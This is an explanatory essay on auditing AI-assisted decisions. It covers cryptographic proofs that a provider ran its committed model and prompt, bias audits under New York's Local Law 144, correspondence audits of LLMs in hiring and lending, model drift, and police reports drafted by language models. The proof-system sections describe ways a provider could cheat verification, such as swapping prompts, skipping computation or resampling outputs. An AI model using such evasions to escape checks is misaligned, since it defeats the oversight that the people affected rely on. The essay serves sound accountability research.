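Suppose a defendant asks a chat model whether to accept a plea offer. The answer may be several paragraphs that explain the options, recommend a lawyer and lean slightly towards accepting. It has no score to compare with an outcome, so the auditor must invent a way to grade the text, and the grade can depend heavily on how the auditor prompts the model. *Position* (2026) measured how often one model produced stereotyped language about occupations. With one family of prompts, the rate was 0.5% even for the worst-scoring group of cases, and with another it was between 6.5% and 23%. An auditor with a 5% limit could pass or fail the same model by choosing the prompts.

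Broward County had a list of everyone it had scored, but no public body has a list of defendants who asked a chatbot about a plea, and many of those defendants probably asked about other things in the same conversation. The provider or deployer may have logs. Without them, an outside auditor has to guess what people typically ask, and the error rate on invented questions may be far from the rate that real defendants experience.

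Outcome data are an even bigger problem. Court records might show that the defendant accepted the offer and received probation, but not whether he consulted a model, whether he followed its advice, or what sentence he would have received at trial. The missing trial sentence resembles the child-welfare problem, but the simple remedy is not available, because defendants who went to trial probably had different cases and nobody recorded who received which advice. False positive and false negative rates have no obvious meaning here, so the impossibility result does not apply, but the auditor also loses the quantities that made the COMPAS dispute precise.

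Even when the model version is fixed, the instructions vary because they include the user's own messages. Two defendants using the same model may get different advice because only one mentioned a sick child, and this could be good advice or unequal treatment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean judicial tasks, found that the most capable models handled rewording well while weaker ones did much worse. Better models may therefore reduce the accidental part of this variation, but they should not remove all of it, since good advice would take the sick child into account.

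An auditor can still test narrow questions with checkable answers, such as the deadline for an appeal. Correspondence audits, which change only a name or similar detail and compare the answers, don't require recorded outcomes. They can show that a model advises two otherwise identical defendants differently, but not which defendant got the worse advice.

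## The visa lottery, and proofs that a model followed its announced rule

An outcome audit can show the public how a score affected thousands of defendants, but a single defendant can't tell whether the court used the same formula on her as on everyone else, even if the formula is published. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed that agencies build systems that let them prove, case by case, that they applied a rule fixed in advance. Its main example was a visa lottery with a short, public rule. Such proofs are much harder to produce for a language model, but since 2025 several researchers have tried and reported the resources required.

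### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Legal scholars had been asking for more transparency about automated decisions for some twenty years. Kroll and colleagues thought that publishing the source code, the obvious way to provide it, would often achieve little. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. If a system learned its rule from data, the code contains the learning method but not the rule. The operator may also have changed the rule by the time anyone has analysed it. Most seriously, outsiders who have studied every line still don't know whether the operator ran that code in a particular case.

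Randomness makes this worse. If a tax office picks some returns for audit at random, many different selections are consistent with the program's code. A corrupt official could rerun the program until it picked the person he wanted, and a computer can do thousands of runs in minutes.

Publishing the code is also not always necessary. A tax office has good reason to hide the signs of evasion it looks for, and the Dutch government made a similar argument about SyRI's indicators. Kroll and colleagues accepted that some secrecy is legitimate and looked for ways to check an agency's conduct despite it. They also had reservations about testing a system only from the outside, because a tester may see that an output changed without learning why.

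What they wanted agencies to prove was procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The agency decided every case by the same rule.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- The rule and the inputs of a case are enough to reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random numbers that went into it.

### Sealed envelopes, hidden proofs and shared dice

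Suppose a housing office has one flat and three applicants, and wants to keep its rule for deciding who qualifies secret for now.

The procedure starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The office writes down the rule, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string and that nobody can feasibly reverse. It then publishes the string. The random number prevents applicants from guessing likely rules, hashing each one and looking for a match. When the office later reveals the rule and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the office has changed even one word of the rule, the result will not match the published string.

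A commitment does not force the office to reveal what it committed to, or ensure that the contents are sensible. Kroll and colleagues suggest that in either case a court could assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and each time you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. Your friend is eventually convinced that the colours differ,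 but still doesn't know which ball is red.

The housing office can similarly commit to its rule (A), an applicant's file (B) and the decision (C), and then prove that applying A to B gives C. If a hash function generates the unpredictable questions instead of the friend, the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. The applicant learns that the committed rule produced her result. If the office uses the same commitment A for everybody, she also learns that the others faced the same rule, without seeing the rule or their files.

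If all three applicants qualify, the office has to draw lots. The office and the applicants each commit to a number, and they open the commitments only when all four are public. Say the numbers are 7, 4, 9 and 3. They add up to 23, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the flat goes to applicant 2 on a list numbered from 0 to 2. As long as one participant chose at random, the others could not have predicted the result. A larger draw needs more random numbers, but software can calculate them all from one starting number, called a seed. Anyone who has the seed can replay the draw.

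### Redesigning the visa lottery

As of 2016, the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery offered 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that had recently sent relatively few immigrants to the United States. The department grouped applicants by country of birth and put each group in random order. A formula determined how many people to take from the top of each list, and those people then went through screening.

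Some applicants suspected that the government was choosing favourites. This suspicion could endanger winners, because people at home might take a visa as evidence of secret work for the Americans. The 2012 lottery also initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

Openness alone could not fix this. The software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. The department could not publish the applications, because many applicants did not want others to know they had applied. Replacing names with record numbers would not have helped much, because an official could have assigned a winning number to a friend after the draw.

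Kroll and colleagues proposed roughly the following procedure:

1. Well before anyone applies, the department rewrites the software to take all its randomness from a seed. It publishes a commitment to the code in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with a random number of its own.
2. Before the draw, it publishes a commitment to the data in all the applications.
3. A public ceremony, like those of state lotteries, produces another random number. The software combines this with the department's number and with a short code calculated from each application. The department cannot steer the result because it fixed its own contributions first.
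4. The department runs the software, announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code and applications produce that list.
5. An oversight body opens the commitments in private and checks that the code does what the statute requires. A court can do the same in a dispute.

Anyone could check the proof in step 4 without seeing an application. But officials could still add invented applicants and give any places they won to people of the officials' choice. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to rule out, and point to methods from electronic voting. They also warn that an agency must include these measures when it designs the system, because adding them later cannot fix a bad design.

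The lottery is close to an ideal case because its rule is in a statute and a fairly simple program can carry it out. The overseers in step 5 can therefore compare the program with the statute, which is much harder to do when the program is a language model.

### What the operator of a language model would have to commit to

An instruction-following model's behaviour depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the text it receives, and how the service picks each token (a word or part of one). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the lottery's problem with random numbers arises at every token.

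*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes what a provider would have to fix in advance, mainly the weights in the exact form the provider runs, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule (the procedure for choosing tokens), and the secret key that generates the rule's random numbers. The exact form of the weights matters because a provider can save money by rounding them more coarsely. The provider combines commitments to all these items into one published identifier, which changes if any item changes. Without this identifier, outsiders may not notice when a company changes the model behind a stable name or runs a different prompt from the one it published.

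A proof for one response shows that the provider has a record of a computation that matches the identifier and produced this response from this request. The record includes any hidden prompts and hidden reasoning. The proof also shows that computational errors and departures from the sampling rule stayed below public limits. It does not show which machine did the work or when. A provider could reconstruct a valid record afterwards, but that would take at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

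Checking the proof requires both the request and the response, which is awkward for an agency that sends its own confidential instructions with each case. The agency would have to commit to those instructions separately and provide a further proof linking them to the request without revealing them to the applicant.

### What such proofs have cost

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and there is a cheap way to check a product without redoing it. Suppose a provider multiplies the row (2, 3) by a table with rows (1, 4) and (5, 6), and reports (17, 26). The checker picks a random number z and tests whether

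17 + 26z = 2(1 + 4z) + 3(5 + 6z)

The two sides are equal for every z. If the provider had reported (17, 27), they would be equal only when z is 0, so a z from a very large range would almost certainly expose the error. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, this check reduces the number of conditions a proof has to cover from about a billion to about two million.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, applied this method to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. The system, ZK-DeepSeek, proves each step in small, separate pieces, then merges the proofs into one whose size does not depend on the model's size. The proof method works on whole numbers, so Wang had to convert the model, which expanded it from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. On a high-end workstation with one graphics card, proving the step that turns the input tokens into numbers took 4,823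 seconds. Proving one of the many steps inside a layer took 19,275 seconds, more than five hours. The method can evidently handle parts of a very large model, but proving a complete response would take far longer on that machine.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang) proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs by requiring the commitment to one layer's output to match the commitment to the next layer's input. Proving one full layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor when the model represented each token with 128 numbers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, uses 768 numbers per token. Wang projects that proving all 12 of its layers would take about 14 minutes with a graphics processor. Wang intends NanoZK for medical, legal and regulatory decisions and for later audits, where people may accept a wait of minutes, rather than for live chat. It can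 also hide the request from the auditor, which would suit an agency with confidential files.

Checking only part of the computation takes far less time. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to the intermediate results of a run, and the verifier then chooses some layers and recomputes a few entries. With LLaMA2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, this added 98.6 milliseconds to a ten-second run, or 0.97%, and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds. The scheme detected 96% of the attacks in the paper's tests. An earlier system that proves every operation, zkLLM, detected all of them but took 803 seconds. However, the verifier in *TensorCommitments* has the model's weights. That could work for an openly released model or a regulator with special access, but a commercial provider would be unlikely to give its weights to a rejected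 benefit claimant.

FlashProve-Next comes closest to what that claimant would need. It keeps the weights and hidden prompts secret, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. It also leaves the model in its normal number format. Converting a model to another format can occasionally make it choose a different token from the one the service produced, and then even an honest provider can't give a valid proof of its output.

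It too uses sampling to reduce the work of proving. After the response is finished, the provider commits to the record of the run, and a random draw selects which parts it must prove. The draw samples from three pools, which cover the computation on the input, the computation behind the output, and the choice of tokens. In the strictest run, it took 105 samples from each. If half of a pool were wrong, the chance that all 105 samples missed the errors would be 2^−105. A dishonest provider could try again many times, but even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be below one in a trillion.

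A faster setting uses 51 samples per pool and lowers the guarantee to about one in a million. In this setting, an outside party supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to the response, much as the lottery ceremony follows the department's commitments.

| Model and number of samples | Total time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 150 MB |
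| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 8.4 MB |

The names give the approximate number of weights in billions. The second run also used newer software and a different graphics card, so the smaller number of samples explains only part of the improvement. The third run shows that the software can handle a four-billion-weight model, but the guarantee is weak because, with two samples per pool, a provider that got half of one pool wrong would escape detection about one time in four. For a 30-billion-weight model, Song proved only a component of the computation, not a full response.

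The 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the response. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every response but prove at most 1% of them. This might deter a provider from secretly using a cheaper model for every response. It is less useful to a claimant who wants a proof for her own case, although an agency might be able to reserve proofs for contested decisions if it kept the necessary records.

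The system detects a swapped hidden prompt without relying on samples. The published identifier depends on the prompt, and every proof recalculates it from the prompt without revealing the prompt. The proof also requires the text the model processed to contain that same prompt. If the provider has swapped the prompt, entering the new one in the calculation gives the wrong identifier, while entering the old one fails to match the processed text. Song tested 13 kinds of cheating on the smallest model, including an altered hidden prompt, skipped layers and coarsely rounded weights. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest response.

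The guarantee is much looser for the rest of the computation. Song writes that, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and still pass. The random checks should catch much of this in practice, but the guarantee applies only when the share skipped or replaced reaches one half. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of saving money are crude, and that sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the computation wrong.

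That is a reasonable defence against a provider that cuts costs. But when a model helps decide people's cases, changing one word may be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a response consists of 200 tokens of reasoning that end in "reject", and someone has altered only that last word. Checking 51 tokens at random would miss the change about three times in four. The system also does not stop a provider from rerunning a case with new random numbers until it gets the answer it wants, which Kroll and colleagues' fourth requirement was supposed to prevent. An agency could avoid this second problem by committing to a rule of always choosing the most probable token.

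### An instruction applied alike to everyone

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof does not show that the committed weights are a capable model, so somebody still has to test it. A commitment would make the tests more useful, because an auditor could attach the results to an identifier and the agency could later prove that it had used the same model. Identifiers would not have stopped the Chicago police from switching to versions that RAND had never evaluated, but they would have made the switch hard to overlook.

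Suppose a benefits office tells a model to reject applicants who "did not cooperate", and commits to that sentence, the model and the sampling rule before the first application arrives. The office could then prove to each applicant that it gave the model the same instruction in every case and did not reword it after seeing her file. This would rule out one of the simplest forms of favouritism.

The proof would be just as valid if the instruction were to reject everyone from a particular country. Kroll and colleagues say that their tools cannot show that a rule is lawful or good policy. As a partial remedy, they propose proving specific properties of the rule. A lender could have its software calculate a credit score twice, once with the applicant's gender reversed, and prove that the result was the same. With a language model, this would take a second run and a second proof. Reversing the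 gender would also be harder to define, because a case file reveals it in names, pronouns and medical history as well as in a box on a form.

Vague wording is a deeper problem. "Did not cooperate" might mean missing one appointment or refusing every request for documents. A programmer writing conventional code would have to choose one meaning, and an overseer could compare that choice with the law. A language model can be given the phrase without anyone deciding what it means. The model may in effect apply one reading to one file and another to the next, so two applicants with almost identical files could receive opposite decisions. The proofs for both will be valid, because they show only that the model received the instruction and produced the answer, not that it followed the instruction.

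The cheapest part of Kroll and colleagues' proposal is probably the most useful for most agencies for now. An agency can publish a commitment to its prompt, the name of the model and the settings, then add commitments to each file and answer as it goes along. It doesn't need the provider's help to do this. The commitments cannot prove that the provider ran the named model, but they give a court strong evidence of which instruction the agency had recorded on the day of a decision and whether it changed the wording later. The court can then read the instruction and judge whether it was lawful. The agency has to start before the first case, because a commitment published afterwards could contain whatever instruction it would like to have given.

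## Bias audits of hiring and funding decisions, and how soon they expire

An employer that commits to its prompt in advance can later prove that it used the same prompt for every applicant, but this does not show whether the model favoured men over women. Employers in New York City have had to test hiring software for such differences since July 2023. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, using a method that social scientists first used on human employers. Both kinds of test cover only the version tested, and a provider may replace a language model within months.

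### What New York City requires

New York City's rules are in *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and a regulation that its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The vendor may arrange the audit, but only the employer is responsible for ensuring it happens.

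The main number in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool picks 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. The selection rates are 45% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

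The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for every combination of the two. The combinations can reveal problems that don't show up in the broader groups. In an example that the city published, women have a ratio of 0.98 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.79. That figure is based on only 17 people, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to about 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such erratic figures, but the smallest minorities then often get no result.

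Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. By a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 still lets an employer with a ratio of 0.67 publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination apply. The employer risks a fine under Local Law 144 only if it skips the audit, the publication or the notice. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

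### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the numbers were 14 and 12.

It is unclear from this how many of the others broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent their notices by email. Others had decided that their software fell outside the legal definition, a decision the law largely leaves to them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply.

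The published results also look too good to be representative. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That could be sensible for an employer, since the fines come to at most $547,500 a year and a bad ratio on its website could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

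In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

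The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't amend the audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note that Illinois's human rights act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, so employers there have a standard to meet as well as duties to disclose. Gao, Jiang and Yan mention in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a vendor of widely used screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

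### Whether a recruiter's own prompt counts

Suppose a recruiter pastes a job advertisement and a CV into ChatGPT and asks whether to interview the applicant. New York City wrote its definition of an automated employment decision tool for purpose-built screening software, but parts of it fit this case well. The tool must produce "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a yes or no about an interview is a recommendation. A summary of the CV probably isn't one, although a summary that omits the applicant's best job could harm her just as much.

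The definition also requires that a computer at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much weight they get, in order to make the prediction more accurate. A general-purpose model arguably meets this requirement, because no human decided how it should weigh a degree against five years of experience. A lawyer might object that the provider trained the model to handle text in general, not to pick good employees. But the city deliberately broadened this part of the definition before adopting it, and it would be odd to exempt a model because its maker had no particular job in mind.

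Most cases will therefore depend on how the recruiter uses the answer. The law applies if she relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, but not if she treats it as one opinion among several. The law can cover one recruiter and not another who uses the same prompt and model, and an outsider can't tell which. It also doesn't cover using the model to search for people who haven't applied yet.

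If the law does apply, it is unclear what the auditor should test. The regulation does not specify whether a reworded prompt, or a new model behind the same prompt, counts as a new tool that needs a new audit. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records for an audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Pooling is defensible when the product works the same way for every employer. With a chat model, however, one employer's prompt may require a degree while another's ignores education, so a pooled ratio would not describe either employer's results.

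A recruiter who started last month will not have enough records for an audit, so the auditor may use test data instead. The city's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where they came from. The auditor could make up applications, roughly as researchers do in a correspondence audit.

### Changing only the name

A correspondence audit submits applications that are identical except for one attribute, usually signalled by a name. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, an impact ratio of about 0.67.

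An impact ratio calculated from real applicants is harder to interpret than the result of a correspondence audit. If a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, it may be biased, or the women who applied may have had less experience. In a correspondence audit the qualifications are the same by design, so the name must have caused any systematic difference. The auditor also doesn't need to know who would have done the job well.

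In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried both approaches on the same material. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to rate each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

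The first measure was the impact ratio, and the direction of the racial gap depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but the example shows a weakness in New York's formula for scores, which counts only those above the median. The median rating was 4, so only the 5s would count, and an employer that interviewed everyone with a 4 or better would publish a ratio that did not reflect whom it interviewed.

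For the correspondence audit, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They replaced names, pronouns and titles, and swapped the applicant's college for one of three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that could reveal the real applicant's identity, such as a mention of a husband. Before using these versions, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

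The audit covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5's ratings through several rewordings of the prompt, the removal of the interview transcripts, a change of the school district to a mostly white one in West Virginia, and an added instruction to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

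Gao and colleagues later ran a larger and simpler test. They used the same prompt to ask 14 models for a one-word answer on whether to call a candidate. The test covered 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level jobs, and the profiles in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the study from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference.

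GPT-3.5 favoured Black applicants in one of the two studies and white applicants in the other. The researchers gave it different tasks and may have used different versions, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Either way, an employer can't assume that someone else's audit of "GPT-3.5" applies to its own use.

The four-fifths rule would often miss a gap of two or three percentage points. If a model selects 50% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.94. The 2004 study found a similar gap of 3.2 points, but the ratio was much lower because employers called back fewer than one in ten applicants. With enough pairs, a correspondence audit can detect a small effect of the name at any selection rate.

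An audit that varies only the name can also miss things an impact ratio would catch. An employer that removes names before the model reads a CV would pass the audit automatically. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text. A model could penalise a way of speaking or a type of previous job that is more common in one group, and the audit would not show it.

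### Mortgages and reasons for refusal

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to credit decisions in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real loan applications and changed the applicant's race, either by stating it or by hinting at it with a name or location. Several generations of models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially for riskier loans.

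*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a different result for the language model Gemma-3-12B. Its approval rate rose with the applicant's credit score from about 600 upwards, and the difference between applicants with typically Black and typically white names was negligible and not statistically significant. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the model approved every application regardless of risk. That version would have had an impact ratio of exactly 1 for every group but been useless to a bank, so an audit of equal treatment also needs to test whether the decisions are any good.

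Prompts may reduce a disparity, but not reliably. Bowen and colleagues found, in an earlier version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), that telling the model to be unbiased removed the racial gap. A similar instruction made little difference in Gaebler and colleagues' hiring test. A lender that adds such an instruction should therefore repeat the audit with it in place.

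Correspondence audits have a particular advantage in lending because the auditor assigns protected characteristics such as race instead of estimating them. American law bars lenders from recording these characteristics for loans other than mortgages, so the auditors in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) had to estimate them. They warn that such estimates may considerably understate racial disparities.

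In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or tell her that she may ask for them. With a conventional score, the lender can work out which factors lowered it most. A language model can generate a list of reasons, but the list may not reflect what led to the refusal. The lender could check it with a correspondence test on a single file. If the stated reason is high debt, the lender can lower the debt in the file and run the case again. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation was at best incomplete.

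### The same audit a year later

Each of these results comes from a model at one point in time. Mika Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target*, the study that found signs that a model had changed while its name stayed the same, examined whether such results still hold a year later. It used funding decisions instead of hiring, and its first round was originally meant only to test whether a founder's characteristics influence investment. The prompt told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, decide whether to invest and, if so, name an amount in euros.

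Facchini varied only the founder, using 36 names, three women's and three men's for each of six origins (white American, French, Han Chinese, Latin American, Kurdish and Roma). Each founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). These combinations gave 216 founders, and each model assessed each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

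Four models were tested this way on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. In October 2026, six models assessed the original pitch again, along with five new pitches for businesses such as a physiotherapy app and a market for used children's clothes. The tests used 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In September 2025 GPT-4.1 gave them about €17,000 more on average than other founders, and a year later about €13,000 more. Across all six pitches, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The premium was useful because it was large and appeared in all the models, which made changes easier to see. Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair, since an investor might have good reasons to value a degree from an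 elite university.

Most of the models first audited did not last a year:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available in autumn 2026; OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
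| Mistral Large (November 2024 version) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, the company that hosted it, withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear; only the removal date is documented |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason in this case. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice. These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the customer will be told about changes.

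The replacement models also preferred elite founders, but the form of the preference changed. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement, even though the preference had mostly moved to the decision whether to invest.

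Facchini also found that the preference for women rose between the two DeepSeek models, from a Cohen's d of 0.19 to 0.54. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. New York's audits must cover sex, so a change like this would matter to an employer there.

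### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example with new safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, requests for the model's name go to a different model or to none. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini audited the older model on 14 September, so an employer that kept using the old name could have relied on that audit for only 24 days.

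Google announced this switch in a changelog, and the retirements in the table are public, so there is little doubt that product drift happens. The evidence for version drift is weaker. GPT-4.1 showed clear signs of change only in its overall pattern of preferences. OpenAI may have changed how the model ran, but Facchini can't rule out that the company quietly substituted another model. No document shows either change.

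When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, five of the model names still led to the same product. Three of those models showed no clear change. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders fell by half, but that result was inconclusive. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on Cohen's scale, and the increase held up when the analysis allowed for differences between names. Facchini repeated each run only once, however, so nobody knows how much these models normally vary between runs. Claude's October run was also uneven, with the first fifth of the calls taking 48 minutes and the rest only 18.

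The study has other limits. For three of the four providers, the old model's results were a year older than its successor's, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with anything else that changed in that year. Nobody checked whether people, or the models, associate the 36 names with the intended origins. Facchini developed the theory about drift after collecting the first two rounds of data, and was the only person to classify the providers' documents. The study also tested only one task, funding startups, which may not resemble hiring. Most of these limits make it harder to say why the results changed, but they don't affect the finding that three of the four audited models were no longer available through the same service within nine months.

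### How often to repeat an audit

When the task and prompt are fixed, a correspondence audit works at least as well on a language model as on human employers. The auditor can submit the same application thousands of times without raising suspicion, and can test the exact prompt that the employer uses. The 5,400 calls to Claude in October took little more than an hour, so an employer that has prepared its test applications could run them again whenever it edits the prompt or the provider announces a new model.

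An impact ratio from real applicants takes much longer, because the employer first has to screen enough people. If the provider retires the model after eight or nine months, the audit may be ready only shortly before then. New York's preference for historical data makes sense for software that stays the same for years, but for language models, test data may often be the only current evidence.

One of the two remedies Facchini suggests is to audit a provider's successive models as a group, because a preference they all share will survive a change of model. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this would have worked for elite universities but not for race. In the sequence of three OpenAI models they describe, an audit of the first two would have been a poor guide to racial bias in the third. The 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, the 2024 model favoured Black applicants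 by 0.6 points, and the 2026 model showed no clear difference.

The other remedy is to require providers to keep fixed versions stable, give enough notice of changes, and state in every response which model produced it. This seems more promising, although a version label would not reveal a new safety filter unless the label changed too. Employers can avoid most of the problem by running a model with openly available weights on their own computers, because then nobody else can change it. For employers that prefer a commercial service, the city could make an audit expire when the model or the prompt changes, and after a year at the latest.

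## Police reports drafted by a language model, and the records needed to review them

A criminal case can depend on a single document, often the police report, whereas a hiring audit covers many applicants at once. Since 2024, some American police officers have started their reports from a draft written by a language model. The best-known product for this is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras.

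### From the recording to the signed report

According to Police Magazine, when an officer stops recording, the audio goes to Axon's servers, where software transcribes it in full. The officer selects the type and severity of the incident, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. A variant of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a narrative. The model doesn't use the video, so the draft can include a visible detail, such as a clenched fist, only if someone mentions it aloud.

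The draft contains gaps marked by square brackets. In a sample traffic stop in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), the officer has to add any checks he made on the driver's licence and his reason for giving a warning instead of a ticket. Officers must fill in or delete every gap, and deleting is quicker. They then sign a statement that they have reviewed the text and made it consistent with their memory, and copy the text into the report. Police Magazine reports that Axon restricts the tool to minor incidents and charges by default.

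### What the vendor tells the model

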